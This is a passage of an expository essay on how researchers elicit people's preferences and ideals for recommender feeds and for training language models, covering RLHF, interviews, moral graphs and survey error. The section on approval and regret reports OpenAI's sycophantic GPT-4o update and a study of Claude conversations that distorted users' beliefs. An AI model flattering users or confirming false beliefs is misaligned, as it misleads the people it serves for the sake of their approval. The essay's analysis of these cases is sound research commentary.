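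It is also hard to know when to stop correcting the feed. If the woman who asked for poetry skips every poem for a month, she may still want to read poetry but not be doing it, or she may have changed her mind. Steering the feed back to poetry would help her in the first case but annoy her in the second. Compass periodically shows people what it has done for each goal and lets them revise the goal, so she would at least have a chance to say whether she still wants poetry.

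## Asking people about their values to train language models

Language models also learn from people's choices. Once a model can predict text, companies train it to act as an assistant, and most of them rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a person compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is then

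P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ again maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If people pick A 70 percent of the time, A's score must be about 0.85 higher than B's. The company then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

Each comparison records one choice at one moment. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that it doesn't show why the person chose an answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they had themselves or the public good in mind. It also doesn't show what they would think of the answer a month later. The formula would work just as well with choices made after a week's thought, but these take much longer to collect.

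### A finished essay or some coaching

In a hypothetical example, a student who wants to become a better writer asks a chatbot for help with an essay due tomorrow. The chatbot can either write the essay for her or ask what she wants to argue and comment on her first paragraph. Suppose 70 percent of students in her position vote for the finished essay on the spot, but at the end of term only 25 percent say they would rather have received it.

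If reflective votes carry a share w of the total weight, the finished essay's share of the vote is

0.70(1 − w) + 0.25w = 0.70 − 0.45w

This falls below one half when w is greater than 0.20 / 0.45, so coaching wins once reflective votes carry more than about 44 percent of the weight.

Reflective votes are hard to get. To give them that much weight, a company that collected one for every 99 momentary votes would have to count each reflective vote about 80 times as much as a momentary one. A few unusual respondents could then change the result.

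An assistant trained only on momentary votes could also end up writing the essay far more than 70 percent of the time. The essay scores higher, so training favours it for every student, including the 30 percent who wanted coaching.

The reflective votes can also be wrong. By the end of term, students no longer face the deadline and may forget how much it mattered. The formula can combine the two kinds of vote, but someone has to choose w.

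### Approval now and regret later

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Because the changes were made together, the episode does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

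In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues later looked for a similar pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. They searched for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or writing a personal message for the user to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for such distortion.

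Users gave lower ratings than usual when they seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, but still gave favourable ratings when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are not surprising, since expressions of regret helped researchers identify those cases. The study shows that a company that trains on approval risks rewarding some conversations that users would have reason to regret. It does not show the same person approving of an answer and later changing their mind, because it compares different conversations.

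Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a smaller gap of this sort when they checked 50 conversations between people and language models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes, even though truthfulness was the quality people in the same dataset most often said they wanted. These users may not have noticed the mistakes, in which case their choice would be a poor guide to what they wanted, even if their preferences didn't conflict.

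### Interviews instead of votes

An interview can ask about things that don't appear in either of two answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model question people about how they wanted it to perform a task, much as the feed interviewer built by Popowski and colleagues does. They call the method generative active task elicitation, because the model writes its own questions and bases each one on the answers so far. They tested it on three tasks:

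- **Articles:** predict which of 16 online articles a person would like to read.
- **Moral judgements:** predict in which of 28 situations a person would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- **Email addresses:** predict which of 54 strings of text a person would accept as a well-formed address.

GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes each in one of three ways. It made up cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended questions. Others had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in writing. For the article task, two further groups rated real articles, which the researchers had picked either at random or to cover a range of topics. The study had 388 participants, with about 20 to 30 in most groups.

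Each participant then judged the test cases. GPT-4 used what each person had said to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each case. The score was how much more probability GPT-4 gave to the person's real answer than it had given without any information about them. The researchers measured this improvement minute by minute, so a method scored higher if it produced useful information early.

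Open-ended questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for moral judgements. They also did better than both methods that had people rate real articles. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

The email task shows why a written description can fail. In the first version of the paper, which Li, Tamkin and colleagues posted in 2023, one participant writes that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but then accepts one ending in .edu. On average, GPT-4 predicted participants' judgements of email addresses slightly worse with their descriptions than with no information about the participants, though the difference may be due to chance.

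However, the tasks measure first-order preferences. In the article task, GPT-4 has to find out which topics a person wants to read about, and is tested on whether it can predict which articles they would like to read. The woman who watches cat videos might tell the interviewer that she wishes she liked poetry, then turn down an article about a poet. GPT-4 would lose points if it had used her wish to predict that she would want to read it. Interviews could cover ideals if they used different questions and a different test of success.

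Interviews can also influence people's answers. Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a description. They saw no overall shift, but the groups were so small that they could easily have missed a modest one.

In these experiments, GPT-4 only had instructions to ask informative questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask such questions. They began with profiles of people's tastes in films, which a language model had written from their ratings on MovieLens. A large model ordered the information in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question about each part. The researchers then removed the information piece by piece, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty.

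Each step gave Montazeralghaem and colleagues a training example that paired an incomplete profile with the question that would recover the next missing piece. From these examples, a smaller model learned to ask broad questions first, such as which genres someone likes, and then ask about details such as favourite directors. The researchers report a significant improvement, but they tested the model on simulated users, who answered from the same kind of profile.

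Like return visits, the profiles leave out aspirations that people have not yet acted on, because they come from past ratings. A simulated user asked about such an aspiration would have to answer "I don't know."

### From a slogan to a values card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that interviews many people about their values instead of their tastes and records which values they consider wiser. The result is meant to guide the training of a language model.

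This approach starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend may check that it is open and that the two can talk intimately there. Only the wish for intimacy expresses a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes about the friendship.

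Klingefjord and colleagues identify people's values by asking what they pay attention to when they choose. They define a value as a set of things that people often attend to together in a certain kind of choice and consider part of living well. A values card gives such a set a title and a short summary. "Honesty" can become several cards, because one person attends to the strength of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are.

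In the trial, each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion wanted advice, a parent wanted help with a 10-year-old who refused to do his homework, or someone wanted to know which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 first asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or what someone they admired for it would pay attention to. GPT-4 then drafted a card, which the participant could edit.

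One woman began by calling abortion murder. When the interviewer asked about her own life, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college and said she would have had an abortion. She described how frightened she had been, and said she now considers other people's feelings and looks to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

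A Christian participant objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow another religion. GPT-4 replied that the card would apply only to her own interactions with ChatGPT, not everyone else's. That assurance seems to conflict with the purpose of the process, which is to combine people's values into a shared guide for a model. She accepted the card, but only for fellow Christians. The interview drew out much more than a slogan, but the card left out this condition, which mattered to her.

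### Which value is wiser?

Values cards alone do not determine what a model should do when two values conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask people to compare values in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They call value A wiser than value B in a context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B with other things that matter.

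People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one story, a parent who tried to instil discipline realises that what mattered was a sense of achievement, and that sparking a child's curiosity is a better way to foster it. Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

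If most participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a given context, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and label it with the context. The values and arrows form the moral graph. To find the wisest values in a context, the researchers use PageRank, the method Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values.

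Suppose, to take an invented case, that people judge curiosity wiser than each of three other values, and judge patience wiser than curiosity alone. Curiosity wins three comparisons and patience wins one, so curiosity would come first in a simple count. In PageRank, each value gets a base score, which can be set to 1, and passes on 85 percent of its score (the usual setting) along its arrow:

- Each of the three other values scores 1.
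- Curiosity scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55.
- Patience scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02.

Patience ranks first because it was judged wiser than a value that was itself judged wiser than three others. This ranking assumes that "wiser" carries over from one comparison to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues have some evidence that it does for a single step, but say the question needs more research.

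### The trial with 500 Americans

The trial involved 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. A cycle occurs, for example, if people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A.

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Arrived at a values card | 97% |
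| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two online votes, each with 300 people, in the style of Collective Constitutional AI. In that method, people propose short statements about how a chatbot should behave and vote on one another's. The moral graph process scored higher on every survey question the researchers compared. Some of the difference may come from having a patient interviewer ask participants about their lives, regardless of how good the graph is.

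The paper gives 89 percent as the share of people who found their value's place fair, but an appendix cites the same figure as the share of people with a less wise value who put the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix's claim is stronger, because a person can think that a fair process ranked her value second and still prefer it.

To test whether the graph brings out expertise, the researchers looked at 60 interviews with participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The method is meant to produce this result, but the evidence covers only one value on one topic.

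Participants were also about as likely to pick values that came from other requests (38.3 percent) as values that came from their own (38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. But participants saw only values that software had selected as similar to their own, and some cards may be general enough to suit almost any request.

The biggest weakness is that GPT-4 writes the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A good check would show some participants the reverse story, in which a parent who relied on curiosity learns the value of discipline. If most of them also said this parent had become wiser, which way the arrow points would depend more on how GPT-4 wrote the story than on the values.

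### Judging a value and wanting it

A judgement that one value is wiser than another resembles a second-order preference because it compares ways of choosing rather than options. It is close to Sen's metarankings of tastes. If a father goes from valuing discipline to valuing curiosity and believes he has learned something, he probably doesn't want to go back.

But the participants judged invented people, not themselves. A father could agree that the parent in the story became wiser and still be glad that he himself is strict. Or he might agree and wish he were more like that parent, even if he keeps shouting about homework. Only that wish is a second-order preference, and the question "Did this person become wiser?" does not measure it.

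The judgements also serve a different purpose, which is to choose values that guide what a chatbot does for everyone. A majority decides each arrow in the moral graph. This may be a reasonable way to choose how a chatbot responds to a frightened girl, but a majority of strangers can't settle what she wishes she wanted or what kind of person she wants to become.

### From a graph to a trained model

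Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train a model on a moral graph. In one, people or a language model rate answers by how well they follow the winning values card for the context. In the other, a model writes an answer for each value that applies, and the graph determines which answer ranks higher. The resulting pairs can train a reward model with the same formula as ordinary RLHF, but each label reflects a judgement about values instead of a quick choice between two answers.

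The 2024 paper stops before this stage. It does include a conversation in which GPT-4 looked up suitable cards in the graph and used them to advise a parent whose child didn't want to take Ritalin. This shows that a model can follow the cards once it has looked them up, but one of the researchers played the parent, and GPT-4 had no additional training. At the time, the team was fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph and did not yet know whether users would prefer it. The trial therefore measured what people thought of the process and the graph, not how a model trained on the graph behaves.

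### What people say they want from AI

Researchers can also ask people directly how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers to such a question from the survey in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked them to imagine giving a language model core principles that it would always try to follow, and to describe in two to five sentences how it should and shouldn't behave.

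One researcher sorted the answers using a list of values adapted from an existing framework, marking whether each person wanted a value, rejected it or had mixed views. A second researcher independently did the same for a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages below are approximate.

| What people asked for | Share of respondents |
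|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Kindness, friendliness or support | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Protection from harm | 21% |
| Answers that are easy to understand | 19% |
| Care and openness about uncertainty | 18% |

People who ask for truthfulness want different things. Some want every side of an issue, others want reliable sources or expert consensus, and a few want facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. People disagree more openly about other qualities. Of the 229 respondents who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent rejected it. Some requests have conditions, such as never sounding human unless the user asks for it. A reward model that scores an answer the same way for every user can't satisfy both sides of such disagreements.

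Very little of this concerns people's ideals for themselves. The question is about the chatbot's behaviour, so "be accurate" and "be polite" are first-order preferences, like wanting a plumber to be punctual. Answers averaged about 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale regard them as "top of mind" preferences, not deeply reflective ones. The same is true of some groups of preferences in *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, including honesty, factual truthfulness and whether an AI system should seem human.

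A few answers come closer to ideals. Eighteen percent of respondents did not want AI to push its own position or influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. They may have wanted to protect their own judgement, although others were mainly worried about political bias. One person wanted AI to encourage people to care about others and all life. Only nine people mentioned wisdom, which the researchers described in terms of personal growth.

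Nobody mentioned meaning in life or inner harmony, but this is weak evidence of how much people care about them. The list treats values as traits of the AI system, so "inner harmony" means that the system should be at peace with itself. The list has no separate category for what users want to become.

The student who wants to become a better writer could easily answer the survey by asking for a truthful, helpful and polite assistant. An assistant that writes the essay and one that coaches the student would both fit that description.

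## Errors in reports of one's own ideals, and how to detect them

Suppose a woman says in a survey that she would ideally read the news for 40 minutes a day, but her phone shows that she reads it for ten. The phone's record doesn't show whether 40 minutes is really her ideal. She may have picked the number without much thought or because it sounds respectable. But she may also wish to read more than she does, and researchers ask about ideals to learn about wishes that people don't act on.

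Reports of ideals are harder to check than most survey answers. If a respondent says how often she goes to the gym, a researcher can compare her answer with the gym's entry log, but no log shows how often she wishes she went. A researcher who rejected every reported ideal that conflicted with behaviour would keep only the ideals people already live up to. A recommender trained on those would learn little more than it could from clicks.

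Researchers can test reported ideals for particular errors without judging them by whether they match the person's behaviour. For example, they can check whether an answer changes when it is given anonymously, when it has consequences, or when the person is asked again a month later. Each test detects only some errors, so an answer that passes one test may still be wrong.

### Forecasts that a later rating can check

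If people know little about themselves, their answers may add nothing to what a platform can work out from data. *You Know What You Will Like* tests this for films. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens showed members film titles on its homepage and asked those who hadn't seen a film how they thought they would rate it. Members made 26,020 guesses and, in 551 cases, rated the film at least a day later. The researchers left out faster ratings because most came within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched the film.

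They compared the guesses with predictions from MovieLens and from several models they trained themselves. The best of these models combined all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member.

| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of a member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
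| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Adding members' guesses to the combined model cut its mean squared error by 26 percent. Their earlier guesses about other films were no substitute, so a platform probably can't ask about a few films and infer the rest. But members were not clearly better than the combined model at ordering films, since the difference could be due to chance.

People might also rate a film as they had predicted, to be consistent. To check, the researchers looked at 238 guesses about films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. These guesses could not have influenced the ratings, yet they correlated with them at 0.67. MovieLens's predictions and the trained recommenders did as well or slightly better on these films, most of which were popular titles rated by very active members. Asking people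 therefore seems to help most when a platform has little data on them or on the film.

The study is good evidence that people know things about their tastes that a platform's data do not contain. However, it tests people's forecasts of what they will like, not their ideals, and a later rating can check only the forecasts.

### Stated interests and clicks

A comparison with behaviour is harder to interpret when people report general interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analysed six months of data from a mobile news app whose users had chosen categories of interest. For 77 percent of 698 users, the category they clicked most was one they had chosen.

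Much of this agreement would occur by chance. When Park shuffled the chosen interests among users, the figure was still 62 percent. One reason is probably that a single category received 69 percent of all clicks, so another user's list would often include it too.

Agreement was weaker for a user's three most-clicked categories. Park measured it by dividing the number of categories that were both chosen as interests and in the top three by the number that were at least one of these. If a user chose five interests and two were among her top three, the overlap would be 2/6, or 0.33. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling. This measure is strict, since a user who chose five interests could score at most 0.6. Sparse data also lowered the average, which was 0.31 for users with at least ten clicks.

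The low overlap doesn't show that people misreported their interests. About 65 percent of clicks came from headline sections, where someone interested in science may open a story about an election because it is the day's main news. The agreement is also hard to interpret, because users could edit their interests and the data contain only the latest version. Some people may have changed their lists to match what they read. Park concludes that stated interests, recommendations and clicks are all informative, but that none can replace another.

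### Answers that make people look good

Social desirability bias is a worry with reports of ideals, because people can easily claim good ones. The simplest test is to randomly assign people to answer anonymously or by name. Suppose those who give their names say they would ideally read 40 minutes of news a day on average, while those who answer anonymously say 32. The eight-minute difference is an estimate of how much being identified raises the average answer.

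This test does not detect answers people give to flatter themselves. The woman with the news habit may like to think of herself as well informed, even in an anonymous survey. Eight minutes would then underestimate the total bias.

Indirect questions can hide a person's answer even from the researcher. In a list experiment, one group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would be happy never to read the news." If the first group's average count is 2.1 and the second's is 2.4, about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 12 percent agree when asked directly, many of the others who agree are probably hiding their view. The estimate depends on the extra statement not changing how people count the others, and the groups must be large because the counts vary for many other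 reasons.

A list experiment can show that a survey is biased, but it can't correct the training data person by person. It gives only the share of a group who agree, and training a recommender requires knowing which users agree.

Researchers can also ask about someone else, as Kim and colleagues did when they had participants build a feed for an invented user. A person who is embarrassed to want celebrity gossip may admit that "someone like me" would want it. But she may also put more serious news in her own feed than in the invented user's because she thinks other people have worse taste, so the difference between her answers mixes social desirability bias with her beliefs about others.

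### Answers that cost nothing

People can also name an ideal that they would abandon as soon as it had consequences, since any answer is equally easy to give. Researchers can test such answers by offering a binding limit or a price, as Allcott and colleagues did with screen time.

Another way to detect errors is to apply people's stated ideals to decisions that affect them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first saw a series of rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A rather than C. For each rule, participants could have it applied to their choices or choose for themselves. A random draw at the end determined which of their decisions counted for money, so participants who adopted a rule they didn't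 believe in might get a lottery they didn't want.

Similarly, a news app could ask someone how much serious news she would ideally read, then offer to choose her first ten articles for the next day to match that amount, with no option to change them until the day after. Someone who had named a high figure to make a good impression would have a reason to decline.

If someone who says she wishes she read more serious news accepts an offer of ten such articles, that is good evidence that she meant it. Refusal is harder to interpret, because she may sincerely have that wish and still not want to read ten articles after a long day at work. The more time, effort or money an answer requires, the more it depends on what she wants at the moment, an influence that the question about ideals was meant to avoid. The amount she would pay also reflects her income as well as the strength of her ideal, since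 five dollars means more to a student than to a surgeon.

### Answers from people who misread their motives

An honest and carefully considered answer can still be wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour and give a plausible explanation instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, almost all said it hadn't.

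This finding is about the causes of behaviour, so it does not directly cast doubt on people's reports of their ideals. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers about their own evaluations and plans. The woman in the example can know that she wants to read more news without knowing why she reads so little.

Many ideals contain a belief about causes. Someone may say he would ideally see fewer political arguments because they keep him up at night. A platform can test this belief by removing the arguments on randomly chosen evenings and recording when he stops scrolling. If he stays up just as late, the arguments weren't the cause. Only he can say how much his ideal depended on that belief, and he might name a different ideal or keep this one because he finds the arguments unpleasant anyway.

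Other ideals depend on a forecast of what it would be like to live up to them, and people can be poor at such forecasts. *You Know What You Will Like* cites an experiment in which people forecast their own reaction to something better after hearing how a stranger had reacted to it than after learning about the thing itself. Someone who thinks she would enjoy reading poetry every evening might therefore learn more from people who have taken it up than from imagining it.

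A trial is a more direct test. A platform could give people the feed they describe as ideal, then ask them a month later which feed they want. If most of them want their old feed back, they probably misjudged what the new one would be like. But a trial can also change what people want, so a different answer doesn't prove that the original one was mistaken.

### Ideals that always start next week

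Some people mean what they say about the future but choose differently when the time comes. In a 1999 study by Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman, people were more likely to choose a serious film to watch on a later day than on the same day.

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) looked for a similar pattern among customers of an online DVD rental service. It distinguished "want" films, such as action films, which are attractive mainly for their short-term benefits, from "should" films, such as documentaries, whose benefits come later. Over four months, customers kept should films significantly longer than want films. They were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the should film first.

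That effect on the order was modest. The blog post *Study confirms what most Netflix renters already know* quotes the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which describes a "2% increase" in reversals from a baseline of 12 percent. This probably means a rise from 12 to 14 percent, in which case customers kept most pairs in the same order. According to the post, the difference between want and should films also shrank as customers gained experience with the service.

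A customer who leaves a rented documentary on a shelf for three weeks may really have wanted to see it but been waiting for an evening when she could concentrate. The rental records show when she returned the film, but not what she thought of her choice afterwards.

A researcher can detect this pattern in a survey by asking about the same day at different times. Suppose that on Monday the woman says she would ideally read 40 minutes of news on Friday. On Friday, she says that 15 minutes would be ideal for today and 40 for next Friday. If this happens every week, she never considers 40 minutes ideal on the day itself. A news app that relied on her Monday answers would give her more news each Friday than she then says is ideal.

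The Friday answer may also be wrong, since she may be tired on Fridays and regret the evening later. Asking her on Saturday how much she would have liked to read the day before gives some further evidence. If she says 40, her two calmer answers agree, and Friday looks like the exception. If she says 15, her Monday answer was probably a plan that ignored how her week would go. But the Saturday answer also requires no effort from her, since she no longer has to do the reading.

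### Letting people correct themselves

When two of a person's answers conflict, a researcher can show the person both and ask which, if either, was a mistake. The researcher then doesn't need an outside standard to judge the answers. The best evidence on this method comes from experiments about risky choices rather than ideals.

Students in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment decided which rules to adopt, then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking those rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it in 30 percent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Their lottery choices therefore indicated little about which rules they wanted to follow, even though money had been at stake when they chose the rules.

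The researchers then showed students each conflict between a rule and their choices. Students could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, only dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict in place in 37 percent.

To test whether students adopted the rules just because the experimenters seemed to approve of them, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as giving C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Students adopted the normal rules about 85 percent of the time and their opposites only about 10 percent of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. A survey of ideals could include similar controls. For example, it could ask whether people would ideally see more posts they find both dull and useless, since anyone who says yes is probably not reading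 the questions.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a different control. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement and presented the same choice in more than one way. They then showed students pairs of their own answers and asked whether it made sense for the answers to be the same or different. About half the pairs were already consistent and served as a placebo. The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later revised inconsistent answers 46.0 percent of the time but consistent ones only 1.9 percent of the time. By the end, their rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent.

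The placebo shows that people don't change their answers whenever someone asks about them. It can't rule out that students guessed the researchers wanted consistency, which Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge as the main limitation of such methods. But students did not become more consistent on one principle, about ignoring what might have happened instead, which suggests they weren't simply trying to please the researchers.

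*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data separately for each of the six rules and found support for only part of the original result. For just two of the rules, students were clearly more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. One was transitivity, and the other says that if you choose A from A, B and C, you should also choose A from A and B.

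Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these rules on 451 people online. Those who had broken it revised 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for those who had broken the opposite rule. The effect persisted but was smaller than in the laboratory. More worryingly, 51 percent of the online participants had adopted the opposite rule, which the original researchers had designed to be unappealing. Many may have been inattentive or willing to accept any rule they saw. Platforms also collect answers online, usually from people with less reason to concentrate.

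The method could work for ideals if both answers are about ideals. Suppose the woman says she would ideally read 40 minutes of news a day, but gives news only ten minutes when she plans how she would ideally spend all her free time. The survey could show her both answers and let her change either, both or neither. If her phone's record shows that she actually reads news for ten minutes a day, that should not be treated as a contradiction, because she can fail to act on an ideal without having misreported it.

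The woman should also be free to leave the conflict unresolved. Choices that look inconsistent can have a good reason, as with Sen's polite guest, who takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one. Making her answers consistent also wouldn't guarantee that they were true, since she might settle on 40 minutes for both only because it still sounds better than ten.

### Random noise

Part of any answer is noise. The woman might say 40 today and 30 next month because she has just read an interesting article, or because she finds it hard to turn a vague wish into a number. Researchers can estimate this noise by asking the same people again once they have had time to forget their first answers.

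People's answers to ordinary survey questions can change considerably within two weeks. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares the answers 200 people gave to the same questions two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to 80 percent of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, but to only 58 percent of items in a personality test. In economic games involving money, they made the same choice 53 percent of the time.

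People changed many of their answers to the personality items, but their overall scores for each trait correlated at 0.88 between the two occasions. This suggests that combining several questions about an ideal would give a steadier measure than asking one.

The MovieLens data also include cases where members guessed their rating of the same film twice, at least 30 days apart. These guesses correlated at 0.80. Members' repeated ratings of films they had seen were typically made three years apart. These ratings correlated at 0.86 but were identical only 49 percent of the time, so even reports of past enjoyment are somewhat noisy.

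There appears to be no published test–retest study of desired attitudes, or of ideal ratings like those Khambatta and colleagues used. This is a serious gap, because the figures for other questions may not apply to these. Ideal ratings could be much less stable than film ratings, since people have watched hundreds of films and rated many of them, but may never have thought about how much they would ideally want to read a particular article. They could also be more stable, if people rely on a fixed idea of what a good person reads.

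### How much weight to give an answer

If a platform can estimate the noise and bias in people's answers, it can decide how far to trust each one. In an invented example, the platform knows that people's true ideals average 20 minutes of news a day, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. This is its prior, the estimate it uses for a new user before she answers. She then reports an ideal of 40 minutes. Random noise in such reports has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and social desirability raises them by 8 minutes on average.

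If the ideals and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

estimate = prior + k × (report − bias − prior)

where k is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people:

k = 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5

The platform subtracts the bias from her report of 40 minutes, which leaves 32. It then averages 32 with the prior of 20 and estimates 26 minutes. If it ignored the bias, it would average 40 with 20 and estimate 30.

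One way to find k is to ask many people the question twice and correlate their first and second answers. In this example, the correlation would be 0.5. A correlation of 0.8 would mean less noise, and the platform could move 80 percent of the way towards each corrected answer.

Asking the same person repeatedly also reduces noise. With n independent answers, k rises to n/(n + 1). The table shows what happens if her answers keep averaging 40.

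| Number of answers | Weight k | Estimate with bias correction | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 26 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 29.6 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 30.8 | 38 |
| No limit | 1 | 32 | 40 |

Without the correction, asking again increases the error caused by bias from 4 minutes to nearly 8. The platform gives more weight to her answers as they become less noisy, but every answer contains the same bias. The platform would also become more confident in the wrong figure, since consistent answers look reliable. Her answers may not be independent, because she might remember and repeat her earlier ones.

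In practice, the platform would not know her personal bias. An experiment comparing anonymous and named answers could show that the average bias is 8 minutes, but one person might exaggerate by 15 and another not at all. If the bias varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the platform's estimate would still have a standard deviation of about 5 minutes, however many times it asked her.

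The prior can be biased too. If the average of 20 came from an earlier survey with the same wording, it probably includes the same 8 minutes of exaggeration. In that case the true average would be 12, and the estimate from her first answer would be 22 instead of 26. A platform that corrects individual answers but takes its averages from uncorrected answers removes only part of the bias.

### Who chooses to answer

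Honest and stable answers can still mislead if they come from unusual people. The MovieLens question was on the homepage of a site for film enthusiasts, yet 98.8 percent of about three million prompts went unanswered. Of the 22,382 members shown the prompts, 3,200 guessed a rating for at least one film they hadn't seen.

The comparison between guesses and later ratings also depended on which films members chose to watch and rate. They later rated about 10 percent of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they expected to give one. The 551 cases came from just 277 members. When the researchers gave more weight to the types of guess that rarely led to a rating, members still did better than the machines. This correction works only if people who rated a film resemble those who didn't in every relevant way that the data don't record. Platforms make the same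 assumption when they weight survey answers to correct for nonresponse.

The assumption that people's decision to answer a question is unrelated to what it is meant to measure is especially doubtful for questions about ideals. People who are unhappy with their habits may welcome the chance to say so, or may avoid a question that makes them feel guilty.

A survey with a low response rate leaves the views of most users unknown. Suppose 2 percent of users answer a survey, and 60 percent of them say they would ideally use the app less. These people make up 1.2 percent of all users. Based on the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere from 1.2 percent, if nobody who ignored the survey agrees with them, to 99.2 percent, if everybody who ignored it does.

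A platform could narrow the range by paying a random group of users to answer. If half of the paid group responded and 35 percent of those who responded wanted to use the app less, the true share would lie between 17.5 and 67.5 percent. The drop from 60 to 35 percent would suggest that dissatisfied people had been more willing to answer without payment. But some of the paid group might click through the questions just for the money, so the platform would need to check their answers for noise.

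## Whether asking uncovers an ideal or helps to create it

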